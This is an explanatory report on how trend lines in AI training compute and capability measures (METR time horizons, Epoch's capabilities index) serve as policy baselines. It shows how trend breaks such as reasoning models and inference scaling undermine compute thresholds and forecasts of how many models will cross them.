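# Trend breaks in frontier AI progress and the policy baselines they overturn

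## What a policy baseline is and how a trend line supplies one

A policy baseline, also called business as usual, is an estimate of what would happen without the policy or pledge being evaluated. Governments use baselines to work out what a regulation costs and achieves, and negotiators use them to tell a demanding pledge from an easy one. For frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, analysts usually get a baseline by plotting how fast computing budgets or test results have grown and extending the trend line.

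A trend line can serve as a baseline for as long as the trend lasts. A trend break is a lasting change in the level or slope of a trend, or in the link between a measured quantity and what it stands for. AI has had several possible trend breaks since 2022. The United States restricted China's access to advanced chips, developers learned to make models reason at length before answering, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained strong models cheaply. Since late 2025, progress on several measures has sped up again, for reasons that researchers dispute. Each of these developments cast doubt on existing projections and any judgement of policy based on them.

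### Promises that require nothing

Suppose a country promises that its developers will train no model with more than a stated amount of computing before 2030, and keeps its word. If the country had too few chips to reach the limit anyway, the promise had no effect. Additionality is the part of an outcome that would not have happened without the policy or pledge, and here it is zero. Checking compliance will not reveal this, because it only compares the outcome with the promise. Measuring additionality requires comparing the outcome with a baseline, which is a guess at what would have happened without the policy or pledge, since nobody can observe that. Climate negotiators faced this difficulty long before anyone proposed AI pledges.

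The European Commission's *‘Better regulation’ toolbox 2025* (2025), a handbook for officials who assess proposed EU laws, defines a baseline as a "no-policy-change" scenario. In this scenario, relevant national, EU and global policies stay in force, and the economy and technology develop as expected. The baseline for an AI rule proposed today therefore includes the American chip controls, and the assessment counts only the effects the rule adds to theirs. Measuring the combined effect of the controls and the new rule requires a different baseline that includes neither.

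In the handbook's example, a policy makes cars 10% more fuel-efficient. If people drive as much as before, emissions fall by about 10%. If driving grows by 20%, emissions end up about 8% above where they started (1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08). Without the policy they would have risen by 20%, so it still cut them by about a tenth. This is why the European Commission advises analysts to compare a policy's result with the baseline for the same future date, not with the present. It also tells them to keep in mind "plausible surprise events or other kinds of discontinuities", such as a political conflict that raises fuel prices. A projection of past trends will not contain such events, and the handbook acknowledges that they are hard to quantify.

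The American counterpart is Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guidance on regulatory analysis. Executive Order 14192 (Federal Register, 2025) directed the office to revoke the 2023 edition and reinstate the 2003 edition, which long predates large language models.

Official guidance still leaves analysts a good deal of freedom in choosing a baseline. They can make a limit on AI development look effective by assuming very fast growth without it, or pointless by assuming slow growth. Publishing several baselines side by side at least makes that choice visible.

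### What the trend lines measure

Most AI trend lines track either the computing that goes into a model or what the model can do.

The unit of computing is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer. Developers train a model in two stages. In the first, pre-training, the model learns to predict text by training on an enormous collection of it. Post-training, the second, includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to success. Training compute is the total FLOP used in both stages. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task, and each use takes additional computing.

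Forecasters like training compute because they can estimate it from the number of chips and the length of the training run, before anyone has tested the model. Lawmakers have also used it to set compute thresholds, which are levels of training compute above which a rule applies to a model. But training compute is only an input, and it matters mainly as a proxy for capability.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures capability in human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method. METR first has skilled professionals attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. (Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.) At the short end, someone picks the shell script out of four file names, which takes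 three seconds. At the long end, someone spends eight hours or more on a job such as rewriting a trading simulator to run 30 times faster. AI models then attempt the same tasks, several times each, and METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to each model's results:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the task's length in human expert time, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time, since *p* is one half when *t* equals *h*. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons for 80% success were roughly one-fifth as long as those for 50% success. On a curve of that shape, a model with a 5-hour horizon would complete about 80% of one-hour tasks and about 20% of 25-hour tasks.

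METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work unattended. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The tasks are self-contained, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire with no background in the project could do in two hours. A 50% success rate can also combine very different results on individual tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

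The other capability measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, from the research group Epoch AI. It deals with a nuisance of AI testing: benchmarks, the standard tests, saturate within months or a few years. Once the best models all get nearly full marks, the test no longer separates them, and a model from 2020 and one from 2026 may have no useful test in common. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get round this by placing models and benchmarks on one scale:

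$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

*C* is the capability of model *m*, *D* is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and *α* is a slope for each benchmark. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The researchers took 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and searched by computer for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced them all. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if models in between took both the easier tests and the harder ones.

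According to Epoch AI, the current index draws on 41 benchmarks. Its scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only differences between scores are meaningful, as with chess ratings. When the index launched, Epoch AI estimated that a five-point gain corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number leaves out some information about a model's capabilities. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a coding benchmark than its overall capability implied. On GeoBench, which involves images, Google's Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower. A trend in the ECI is therefore a trend in a kind of average, and a particular skill that matters to a regulator could be improving faster or slower.

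### Straight lines on a logarithmic scale

A quantity that doubles at regular intervals shoots upward on an ordinary graph. On a logarithmic scale, where equal steps up the axis multiply the quantity by equal amounts, it makes a straight line:

$$y = a + bt$$

Here *y* is the base-10 logarithm of the quantity, *t* is time in years, *a* is the starting value of *y*, and *b* is the slope in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year. The analyst fits *a* and *b* to past data, then calculates *y* for a later date. The ECI can be plotted without taking a logarithm because each additional point multiplies the time horizon by roughly the same factor.

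People usually quote the slope as a doubling time. A quantity that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) in a year, so a 7-month doubling time means growth of about 3.3 times a year, and a 4-month doubling time means growth of 8 times. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, puts recent growth at about 10 times a year, which is a doubling every 3.6 months.

These doubling times sound fairly close together. Starting from a time horizon of 5 hours, they lead to very different places:

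| Doubling time | Growth per year | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 16 hours | 54 hours |
| 4 months | 8 times | 40 hours | 320 hours |

The starting point is realistic, since METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. The slower line uses the seven-month doubling time that Kwa and colleagues found for 2019 to early 2025. They count 167 working hours to the month, so after two years the slower line reaches about a third of a month's work and the faster one nearly two months'.

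Suppose the leading AI companies pledge to release nothing with a time horizon above 100 hours for the next two years. If time horizons double every 7 months, no model would reach that limit for two and a half years, so the pledge wouldn't constrain the companies. If they double every 4 months, models would reach the limit after about 17 months, and by the end of the pledge the companies would be holding back models with three times the permitted horizon. The pledge's wording and the companies' record of compliance could be identical in both cases, with the entire difference in additionality coming from *b*.

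An error in *a* matters less than an error in the slope because it doesn't compound. The confidence interval around that 320-minute estimate is wide, from 170 to 729 minutes, but a starting value that is wrong by a factor of two makes every later value wrong by the same factor. With a wrong slope the error grows each year, so the two lines in the table are 2.4 times apart after one year, 6 times after two and more than 14 times after three. Even rounding makes a difference, since METR rounds its long-run doubling time of 196 days to 7 months, and the unrounded figure gives 66 hours after two years instead of 54.

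The case for using a straight line on a log scale is mostly empirical. METR reports that an exponential trend fitted the time horizons of models released from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic one. But the equation contains no causes, so it reflects chips, money, research talent and government policy only through their effects on past data. Ho and colleagues, who extend their own capability trend to October 2028, caution that the method "doesn't account for the drivers of the trend". Their extrapolation implies a time horizon of 17 weeks by then, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks that assumes the trend continues.

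### Four ways a projection fails

The mildest failure is a jump in level, where *a* changes and *b* does not. If a new training method doubled every model's time horizon in one month and the doubling time then stayed at 7 months, every later milestone would arrive 7 months early. The old forecast would be too low by a factor of two, and an analyst could correct it by shifting the line up.

A change of slope, such as from a 7-month doubling time to a 4-month one, does more damage to a baseline than a jump does, but the two look much alike at first. Four months into the worked example, the faster line is at 10 hours and the slower one at about 7.4. An analyst who sees a new model measured at 10 hours could conclude that progress had made a one-off gain of a third, and would then expect about 72 hours at the two-year mark. Another could conclude that the slope had changed and expect 320 hours.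 With confidence intervals as wide as METR's, one model isn't enough to tell which analyst is right, and it may take a year of releases to find out.

A projection can also be accurate and still mislead if the quantity it projects is a proxy that has stopped tracking its target. For example, if developers get better answers by letting a model compute for longer at inference, its capability in use rises but its training compute does not, so a threshold based on training compute does not reflect the change. This failure is hard to notice from the trend itself, because every new data point may still sit exactly on the line.

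Finally, the test used to measure progress can change. When METR enlarged its test suite from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, though both estimates used mostly the same models. With the new tasks, two versions of GPT-4 measured 35% and 57% lower and GPT-5 measured 55% higher, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty. Running old models on the new suite would guard against this, but METR did so for only 14 of the 33 it had measured before. Some were no longer available, some would have needed substantial changes to the software around them, and others had been too far behind the frontier to affect the trend. METR's long-run trend therefore combines new measurements with old ones for models from before 2023.

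Time horizon estimates depend on the statistical method as well as the tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistaken penalty in the curve-fitting that made every curve slightly too shallow. Correcting it in March 2026 lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected earlier ones less.

In the same analysis, Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks. A logistic curve gives such failures almost no probability unless it is fairly flat, so they flatten the fit, and a flatter curve crosses the 50% mark at a longer task length. When METR altered the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. Leaving out the publicly available tasks, which would also have been a reasonable choice, lowered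 the estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes.

These problems get worse as models approach the limit of the test, because few tasks remain that they fail. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In the worked example, a 7-month doubling time reaches 16 hours after about a year, and a 4-month doubling time reaches it in less than seven months. Above 16 hours, the tasks cannot reliably show which line the models are following.

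## 2018 to mid-2024: compute projections and the rules written from them

Forecasters extrapolated training compute before they had time horizons to use. In May 2018, OpenAI's *AI and compute* reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from 2017, used more than 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Moore's Law, with a doubling every two years, would have given a sevenfold increase.

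The estimates were decent. When a paper gave enough detail, OpenAI's researchers counted the additions and multiplications for one training example and multiplied by the number of examples. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the training time, usually assuming the chips ran at about a third of their peak speed. For AlexNet, the two methods gave estimates within 10% of each other, at around 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

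Projecting the trend forward was riskier, and OpenAI acknowledged that past trends were "not sufficient to predict how long the trend will continue". But it also thought it would be a mistake to be confident that growth would stop in the short term. The largest runs used hardware costing single-digit millions of dollars, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware, which made absolute limits seem far away. But at the tenfold yearly growth OpenAI described, a $5 million cluster would become a $1 trillion cluster in a little over five years, or a little over six if chips delivered 40% more computing per dollar each year.

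The table below extends the 3.4-month doubling from May 2018, starting at 300,000 times AlexNet's training compute, or about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP. It compares the result with Epoch AI's later estimates for three of the largest language models.

| Model and release date | 3.4-month doubling | Epoch AI's estimate | Projection too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²³ | about 70 times |
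| GPT-4, March 2023 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 2 × 10²⁵ | about 1,000 times |
| Gemini Ultra, December 2023 | 1.3 × 10²⁹ | 5 × 10²⁵ | about 2,600 times |

A 2021 forum post, *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, argued that the trend ended around the time OpenAI published it. Its author counted less than one doubling of training compute between 2018 and 2021, after about ten in the previous three years. Returning to the trend would have required a training run about 100 times the size of GPT-3's, costing $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion. Commenters disagreed about how much compute was used to train AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft. Estimates ranged from 6 × 10²² to 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, partly because DeepMind's description didn't make clear whether 14 days of training applied to each agent or to all of them together. The highest estimate would have put the trend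 roughly on track.

OpenAI's trend line also ended on an unusual system, AlphaGo Zero, which spent most of its training compute simulating games to generate data. Epoch AI found that AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master could by themselves distort the trend, making growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards. It tentatively attributes the rest of the slowdown to researchers being able to scale up quickly while experiments were small compared with the computing already available, but needing large dedicated clusters beyond about 10²² FLOP, which take longer to build and pay for.

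### A slower line that held

By May 2024 Epoch AI had training compute estimates for 333 notable models, meaning those that were highly cited, widely used, historically important or state of the art. Their training compute had grown by a factor of 4.1 a year since 2010, with a 90% confidence interval of 3.7 to 4.6. For frontier models, those in the top ten by training compute at release, the figure was 5.3. Epoch AI recommended using a factor of 4 to 5 a year to summarise recent growth and as a baseline for future growth, before adjusting for bottlenecks or speed-ups.

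The researchers also tested for trend breaks by fitting four curves: a single exponential, an exponential whose slope changes once, an exponential that can also jump at the break, and a hyperbola, whose growth rate keeps rising. They compared the fits with a score that rewards accuracy and penalises extra parameters, then repeated the comparison on 1,000 resampled versions of the data. For notable models, no alternative was robustly better than the single exponential. The exponential with one change of slope had the best score in 42% of the samples, and the one with a jump had the best score in 46%.

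The results differed for frontier models, where both kinds of break fit better than a single exponential in 100% of the samples, with or without the AlphaGo systems. With those systems excluded, the best fit had growth slowing around 2018 to 4.2 times a year. A regulator tracking the largest models would therefore have seen a break that someone tracking all notable models could have missed.

The test also provided little information about the most recent years. For notable models released after February 2022, Epoch AI estimated growth of 4.4 times a year, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 11.8. That interval is so wide that the growth rate could have doubled or halved in those two years undetected.

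As a check, Epoch AI projected forward from GPT-3 to the release of Gemini Ultra. Growth of 4 times a year gave 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and 5 times a year gave 8 × 10²⁵. Epoch estimated the actual figure at 5 × 10²⁵, so both projections were much closer than OpenAI's line would have been. However, the growth rates came from data that included the models being predicted. With only the data available when GPT-3 came out, the rates would have been 3.2 times a year for notable models and 6.9 for frontier models, which would have put Gemini Ultra between 2 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

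The trend has also continued since then. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimated that compute for frontier language models had grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months.

### From scaling laws to legal thresholds

The case for using training compute as a proxy for capability rests on scaling laws, which are regularities in how a model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, falls as training compute rises. A common form is

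$$L(C) = L_0 + A\,C^{-\gamma}$$

where *C* is training compute, *L*₀ is the error that no amount of computing removes, and *A* and *γ* are positive constants fitted to experiments. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, set out the argument that leads from this curve to regulation. More computing lowers the loss, and models with lower loss tend to be more capable. More capable models can do more damage if someone misuses them or if they pursue the wrong objectives. People also use them more widely and rely on them more, which raises the stakes when they fail.

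The curve relates computing only to loss. The correlations between loss and capability and between capability and risk are looser, and Heim and Koessler call training compute "an imperfect proxy for risk". They defend it largely on practical grounds. Training compute is easy to estimate in advance, and a cloud provider can verify it without seeing the model. A threshold also spares small developers because computing is expensive. An Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations, so 10,000 of them would need about five weeks to reach 10²⁵ and a year to reach 10²⁶.

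Two governments adopted thresholds at those levels. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers had to notify the government of current or planned training, report how they protected the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) from theft, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Since August 2025, the provider of such a model has had to notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists the EU threshold as in force and the American order as revoked.

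When Biden signed the order, its threshold was about five times GPT-4's training compute. On Epoch AI's trend, a model would have crossed it in spring 2024. The first model Epoch AI identified above the threshold was xAI's Grok-3 in February 2025, at an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Training compute grows in large, irregular steps, so even a projection with the right growth rate can be wrong by most of a year about when a model will cross a threshold.

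Heim and Koessler wanted compute thresholds to serve only as a first filter, with safeguards chosen by testing the model itself. They expected better algorithms to weaken the link between compute and risk, but thought this might happen gradually. They also recommended counting only pre-training compute, whereas a recital of the EU AI Act also includes fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) and the generation of synthetic data. The difference seemed small, since fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and the most they knew of was about 14%, leaving aside one small robotics model. But they cited estimates that post-training improvements could raise capability as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. Post-training could therefore already make a model much more capable while adding little to its total compute.

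### Kumar and Manning's forecast

As training compute grows, more models exceed a fixed compute threshold each year. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) estimated how many models would do so. They started with the total computing power available for AI, set aside a share for training, and divided that share among models of different sizes.

Kumar and Manning considered two estimates of how fast total AI compute would grow. Training compute in Epoch AI's database had grown 6.3 times a year from 2017 to 2023. Dean's 2024 forecast was only 3.4 times a year, based on growth in the number of chips (1.35 times), their efficiency (1.65 times) and the proportion of them used for AI (1.5 times). Kumar and Manning gave the lower figure three times the weight of the higher one, a choice they admit is subjective, and got 4.1. They then assumed that 40% of this compute would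 train publicly released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028, with the rest going to other uses, including inference and research experiments. Estimates of the split varied widely, and an Epoch AI model put training at 90% in 2024.

To divide the training share they used a regularity in the data from 2017 to 2023:

$$F(m) = \left(\frac{m}{M}\right)^{k}$$

*F* is the fraction of a year's training compute that goes to models of size *m* or smaller, and *M* is the size of the largest model, both measured in FLOP. The exponent *k* had stayed between 0.9 and 1.1. When *k* is 1, models up to a tenth the size of the largest get 10% of the compute and larger ones get 90%. The largest model's share of the total had ranged from 15% in 2022 to 46% in 2020, so Kumar and Manning let it vary from 5% to 50%. A low share means that many developers train near the frontier. Kumar and Manning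 ran the calculation 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities, each time drawing models at random until they had used up the compute.

The table gives their median forecasts for the total number of models released by the end of each year, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Training compute | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
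| Above 10²⁶ FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10²⁷ FLOP | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |

The forecast can serve as a baseline for judging a pledge. A pledge to release no models above 10²⁷ FLOP during 2025 would have changed nothing relative to the forecast, which contains no such models that year. The same pledge extended to the end of 2028 would hold back about 27 models.

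A regulator's workload could be smaller or larger than these counts suggest. Some of the models will be released only in China, where EU and American rules would not apply, and image and video generators may not qualify as general-purpose. The forecast also leaves out companies that modify a large model, though they could acquire duties of their own. Kumar and Manning suggest that governments either build more capacity and lighten the duties for less risky models, or narrow the rules' scope.

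Kumar and Manning also tried thresholds that move with the frontier. They forecast that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date would catch a median of 14 to 16 new models each year from 2025 to 2028, with intervals that together span 6 to 35. The count is stable largely because the forecast uses the same assumptions every year about how computing is divided among models. Faster growth makes both the total and the largest model bigger, so it mostly cancels out. A moving threshold would therefore cover a roughly similar number of models even if the forecast growth rate were wrong. But it would stop covering some models that remain just as dangerous. They note that the choice between fixed and moving thresholds depends on whether risk comes from the absolute amount of computing or from being near the frontier.

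When they applied the method to 2020–2023, every actual count fell inside their 90% intervals. They call this considerable evidence for the forecast. That seems too generous, because they had used data from those same years to set the ranges for the uncertain quantities, and some intervals were very wide. The interval for the number of models above 10²³ FLOP by 2023 was 36 to 128.

### Epoch AI's projection and an uncertain count

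A month later, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected the size of the largest training run from investment, chip performance per dollar and the length of the run. It then sampled a growing number of models from the historical distribution of sizes below that maximum. In the median scenario, the largest run grows by a factor of 4.6 a year and needs a $200 billion cluster by 2030. The researchers had first assumed $300 billion, but lowered the figure when they found that the projected training runs would together need an unreasonable amount of electricity.

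Epoch AI's median projection for the number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP is 10 by the start of 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and 80 by the start of 2028. Kumar and Manning's medians for those dates are 7, 24 and 47, and Epoch AI's figure of 80 is near the top of their interval for 2028. If past trends continue, Epoch AI expects more than 200 such models by 2030. It expects about 60 if investment levels off and only one or two developers stay at the frontier, and more than 500 in a boom.

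Epoch AI ran a harder back-test. Using only data up to 2019, before GPT-3, the researchers extrapolated how many new models would exceed each of four high compute thresholds in 2024, and missed by 8.5 models on average. With data up to 2022, they missed by 5. Unlike the actual projection, the back-test did not derive the trend from investment and chip prices, so it supports the extrapolation more than the scenarios.

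Either projection can be checked against Epoch AI's list of 33 publicly known models above 10²⁵ FLOP, the latest of them from about May 2025. Kumar and Manning's medians imply about 32 for that month, which is close to Epoch AI's count, but the count itself is uncertain. Only nine of the 33 compute estimates carry Epoch AI's high-precision label, and ten are marked speculative. Another 22 models are probably below the threshold, though Epoch AI cannot rule out that they exceed it. The true number could be anywhere from the low twenties to the mid-fifties.

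The uncertainty comes mostly from secrecy. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their most compute-intensive models, and that recent American models have no reported training compute. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers and found that training compute was among the subjects they were most secretive about. AI21 Labs, one of the more open companies, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but withheld it in 2025.

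When developers publish too little about a model, Epoch AI often estimates its training compute from its benchmark scores. In tests on models with known figures, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size could put Claude 3 Opus or Gemini 1.5 Pro, each estimated at 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, below the EU threshold. The estimates also can't be used to test whether compute still predicts capability, because the method assumes that relationship. Epoch AI did not apply the method to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which might not follow the usual relationship.

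### Assumptions the projections shared

Both projections assumed that the supply of money, chips and electricity would continue at roughly the historical rate. Both allowed for error in this assumption, but neither modelled a political shock to the chip supply. Their data partly reflected the effect of the American chip rules of 2022 and 2023 but did not isolate it.

The forecast also excludes any effect of the thresholds themselves. That suits a policy baseline but makes later comparisons with the actual number of models harder to interpret. If fewer models than expected exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, developers may be avoiding the EU's duties, or the forecast may have been wrong.

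Neither projection included algorithmic efficiency, so a model above 10²⁵ FLOP counts the same in 2028 as in 2024. Epoch AI cites estimates that efficiency improves by 1.8 to 5.3 times a year. Over four years, that would make the same amount of compute between 10 and nearly 800 times as effective. Even a correct count of models above the threshold could be a very poor measure of their capabilities. Supporters of thresholds allowed for this drift, but their case depended on it being slow enough for regulators to adjust.

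The projections assumed that a capable model comes from one large training run. Epoch AI counted DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as a single model because DeepSeek made R1 by post-training V3, even though such variants can matter in their own right. Kumar and Manning included post-training in the share of compute they assigned to training, but did not give it a separate trend. They counted inference only as a use of compute that left less for training. Epoch AI assumed "a familiar training compute paradigm" and called the effect of inference on training compute an open question, although OpenAI had by then been selling access to o1 for several months.

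## September 2024 to 2026: reasoning models move computing to post-training and inference

Epoch AI and Kumar and Manning assumed in their projections that larger training runs produce better models. By autumn 2024, some of the people doing those runs had begun to doubt this. Unnamed employees of the leading companies told reporters that going well beyond GPT-4's size had brought only modest gains. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the companies reportedly unhappy with their latest large pre-training runs.

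Many researchers blamed a shortage of text. Caputo cites an estimate that the world holds about 300 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), while leading models seemed to use about 15 trillion. To get the most from their compute, developers usually enlarge the model and its training text by the same factor, so 20 times as much text could support a training run about 400 times larger. But good text seems to have been scarcer. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an essay by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, cites court documents in which Meta's staff turned to LibGen, a library of pirated books, because they could not match GPT-4 without it.

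Another explanation was a shortage of chips. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had around 500,000 AI chips (GPUs) at the start of 2025. Each new GPT generation had used about 100 times more training compute than the last, so the next one would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP. Training it would have tied up nearly half of OpenAI's chips for about three months, when the company also needed chips to serve customers and run experiments.

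These explanations imply different baselines. If a shortage of good text was the limit, training runs might stay near their 2024 size for years, whereas a shortage of chips would ease as new data centres opened. Journalists mostly wrote that scaling was over, and the lukewarm reception of OpenAI's very large GPT-4.5 in February 2025 seemed to support them.

On 12 September 2024, shortly before the gloomy reports, OpenAI announced o1, the first prominent reasoning model. Developers train reasoning models to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI published two charts of o1's accuracy on AIME, a hard mathematics competition for American school students. Accuracy rose with the compute used for reinforcement learning in one chart, and with the compute the finished model used on each problem in the other. Both charts had logarithmic compute axes, so each further gain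 in accuracy required multiplying the compute.

### How a model learns to reason at length

A pre-trained model can already write out its working, since its training text contains worked solutions, but it tends to do so briefly and doesn't recover well from mistakes. Reinforcement learning improves this without anyone having to write model solutions. OpenAI has not published o1's recipe. The simplest version of the methods that other developers have described starts with a collection of problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums with a known result or code that must pass a set of tests. The model attempts each problem several times, and because it picks its words partly at random, the attempts differ. The program gives each attempt a mark, *r*, of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then adjusts the model's weights, *θ*:

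$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} (r_i - \bar r)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

Here *x* is the problem, *yᵢ* is the model's *i*-th attempt, and *π* is the probability that the model writes that attempt. The gradient, *∇*, gives the direction to move the weights to make the attempt more likely. The term in brackets compares the attempt's mark with the average to set how far to move the weights, and whether to move them in that direction or the opposite one.

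Suppose the model gets 2 attempts right out of 16. The average mark is 0.125, so each correct attempt has a weight of +0.875 and each wrong one −0.125. The update makes everything in the two successful attempts somewhat more likely, including any useless remarks. Over many thousands of problems, useless remarks turn up about as often in failures as in successes, so their effects roughly cancel out, while habits that lead to correct answers become more likely.

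Reasoning chains can grow longer during training even if developers don't reward length. A model performs a roughly fixed number of operations for each token it writes, so it can do little computing on a problem if it answers immediately. Writing out steps allows more computing and lets the model refer back to intermediate results. An attempt in which the model checks a step, notices an error and tries another route is more likely to end with the right answer, so training strengthens checking and backtracking, which make the chains longer.

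More training compute helps partly because it brings harder problems within reach. If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, every bracket in the formula is zero and the model learns nothing from it. Once the model has improved enough on easier problems to solve the hard one occasionally, it can learn from that one too. Epoch AI, writing with policy staff from Google DeepMind, gives the example of DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which improved from 10% to 71% on AIME in 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. This took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training the underlying model.

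More inference compute helps in two ways. The model can write a longer chain, with more room to explore and correct itself, or it can make many attempts and keep the best. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, and a program can recognise a correct answer, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

A model that solves a problem on 2% of attempts would solve it at least once 64% of the time with 50 attempts and 98% of the time with 200. The gain is smaller without a reliable checker, because someone still has to pick out the right answer. If the model's success rate on a single attempt is zero, more attempts won't help.

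The early gains required little training compute. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1, which it thinks OpenAI built on GPT-4o. At its high setting, o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. On the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark, it scored 95%, compared with 50%. The extra training probably used less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. Epoch AI thinks using the same compute for more pre-training would have made almost no difference. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of longer answers.

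### A better model from a smaller training run

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. It outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding and search. It also very likely used less training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). No earlier numbered GPT had used less than its immediate predecessor.

OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute, and Epoch AI's estimates disagree. Epoch AI based one estimate on a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at 40% of their peak speed, which gives 1 × 10²⁶ to 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Its list of large models gives 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, labeled low-precision. The higher range is more believable because the evidence about the cluster is more direct. The difference matters for regulation because the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold lies between the two estimates.

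Epoch AI attributes the smaller run to the new reinforcement learning methods, which let developers cut pre-training compute by roughly a factor of ten and get the same performance. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model that needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could now be matched with $20 million and $2 million. The factor of ten is based on limited data and varies by benchmark.

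The new methods explain how GPT-5 could be smaller, but OpenAI could also have applied them to GPT-4.5 and perhaps got an even better model. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts an enormous number of tasks, and a larger model takes longer on each one and costs more to run. Developers also need many trial runs to find settings that work, and new sets of tasks with reliable checks. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and people had been expecting GPT-5 since late 2023. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve, but Epoch AI is unsure how much this mattered, since OpenAI could have trained a small model to imitate a large one.

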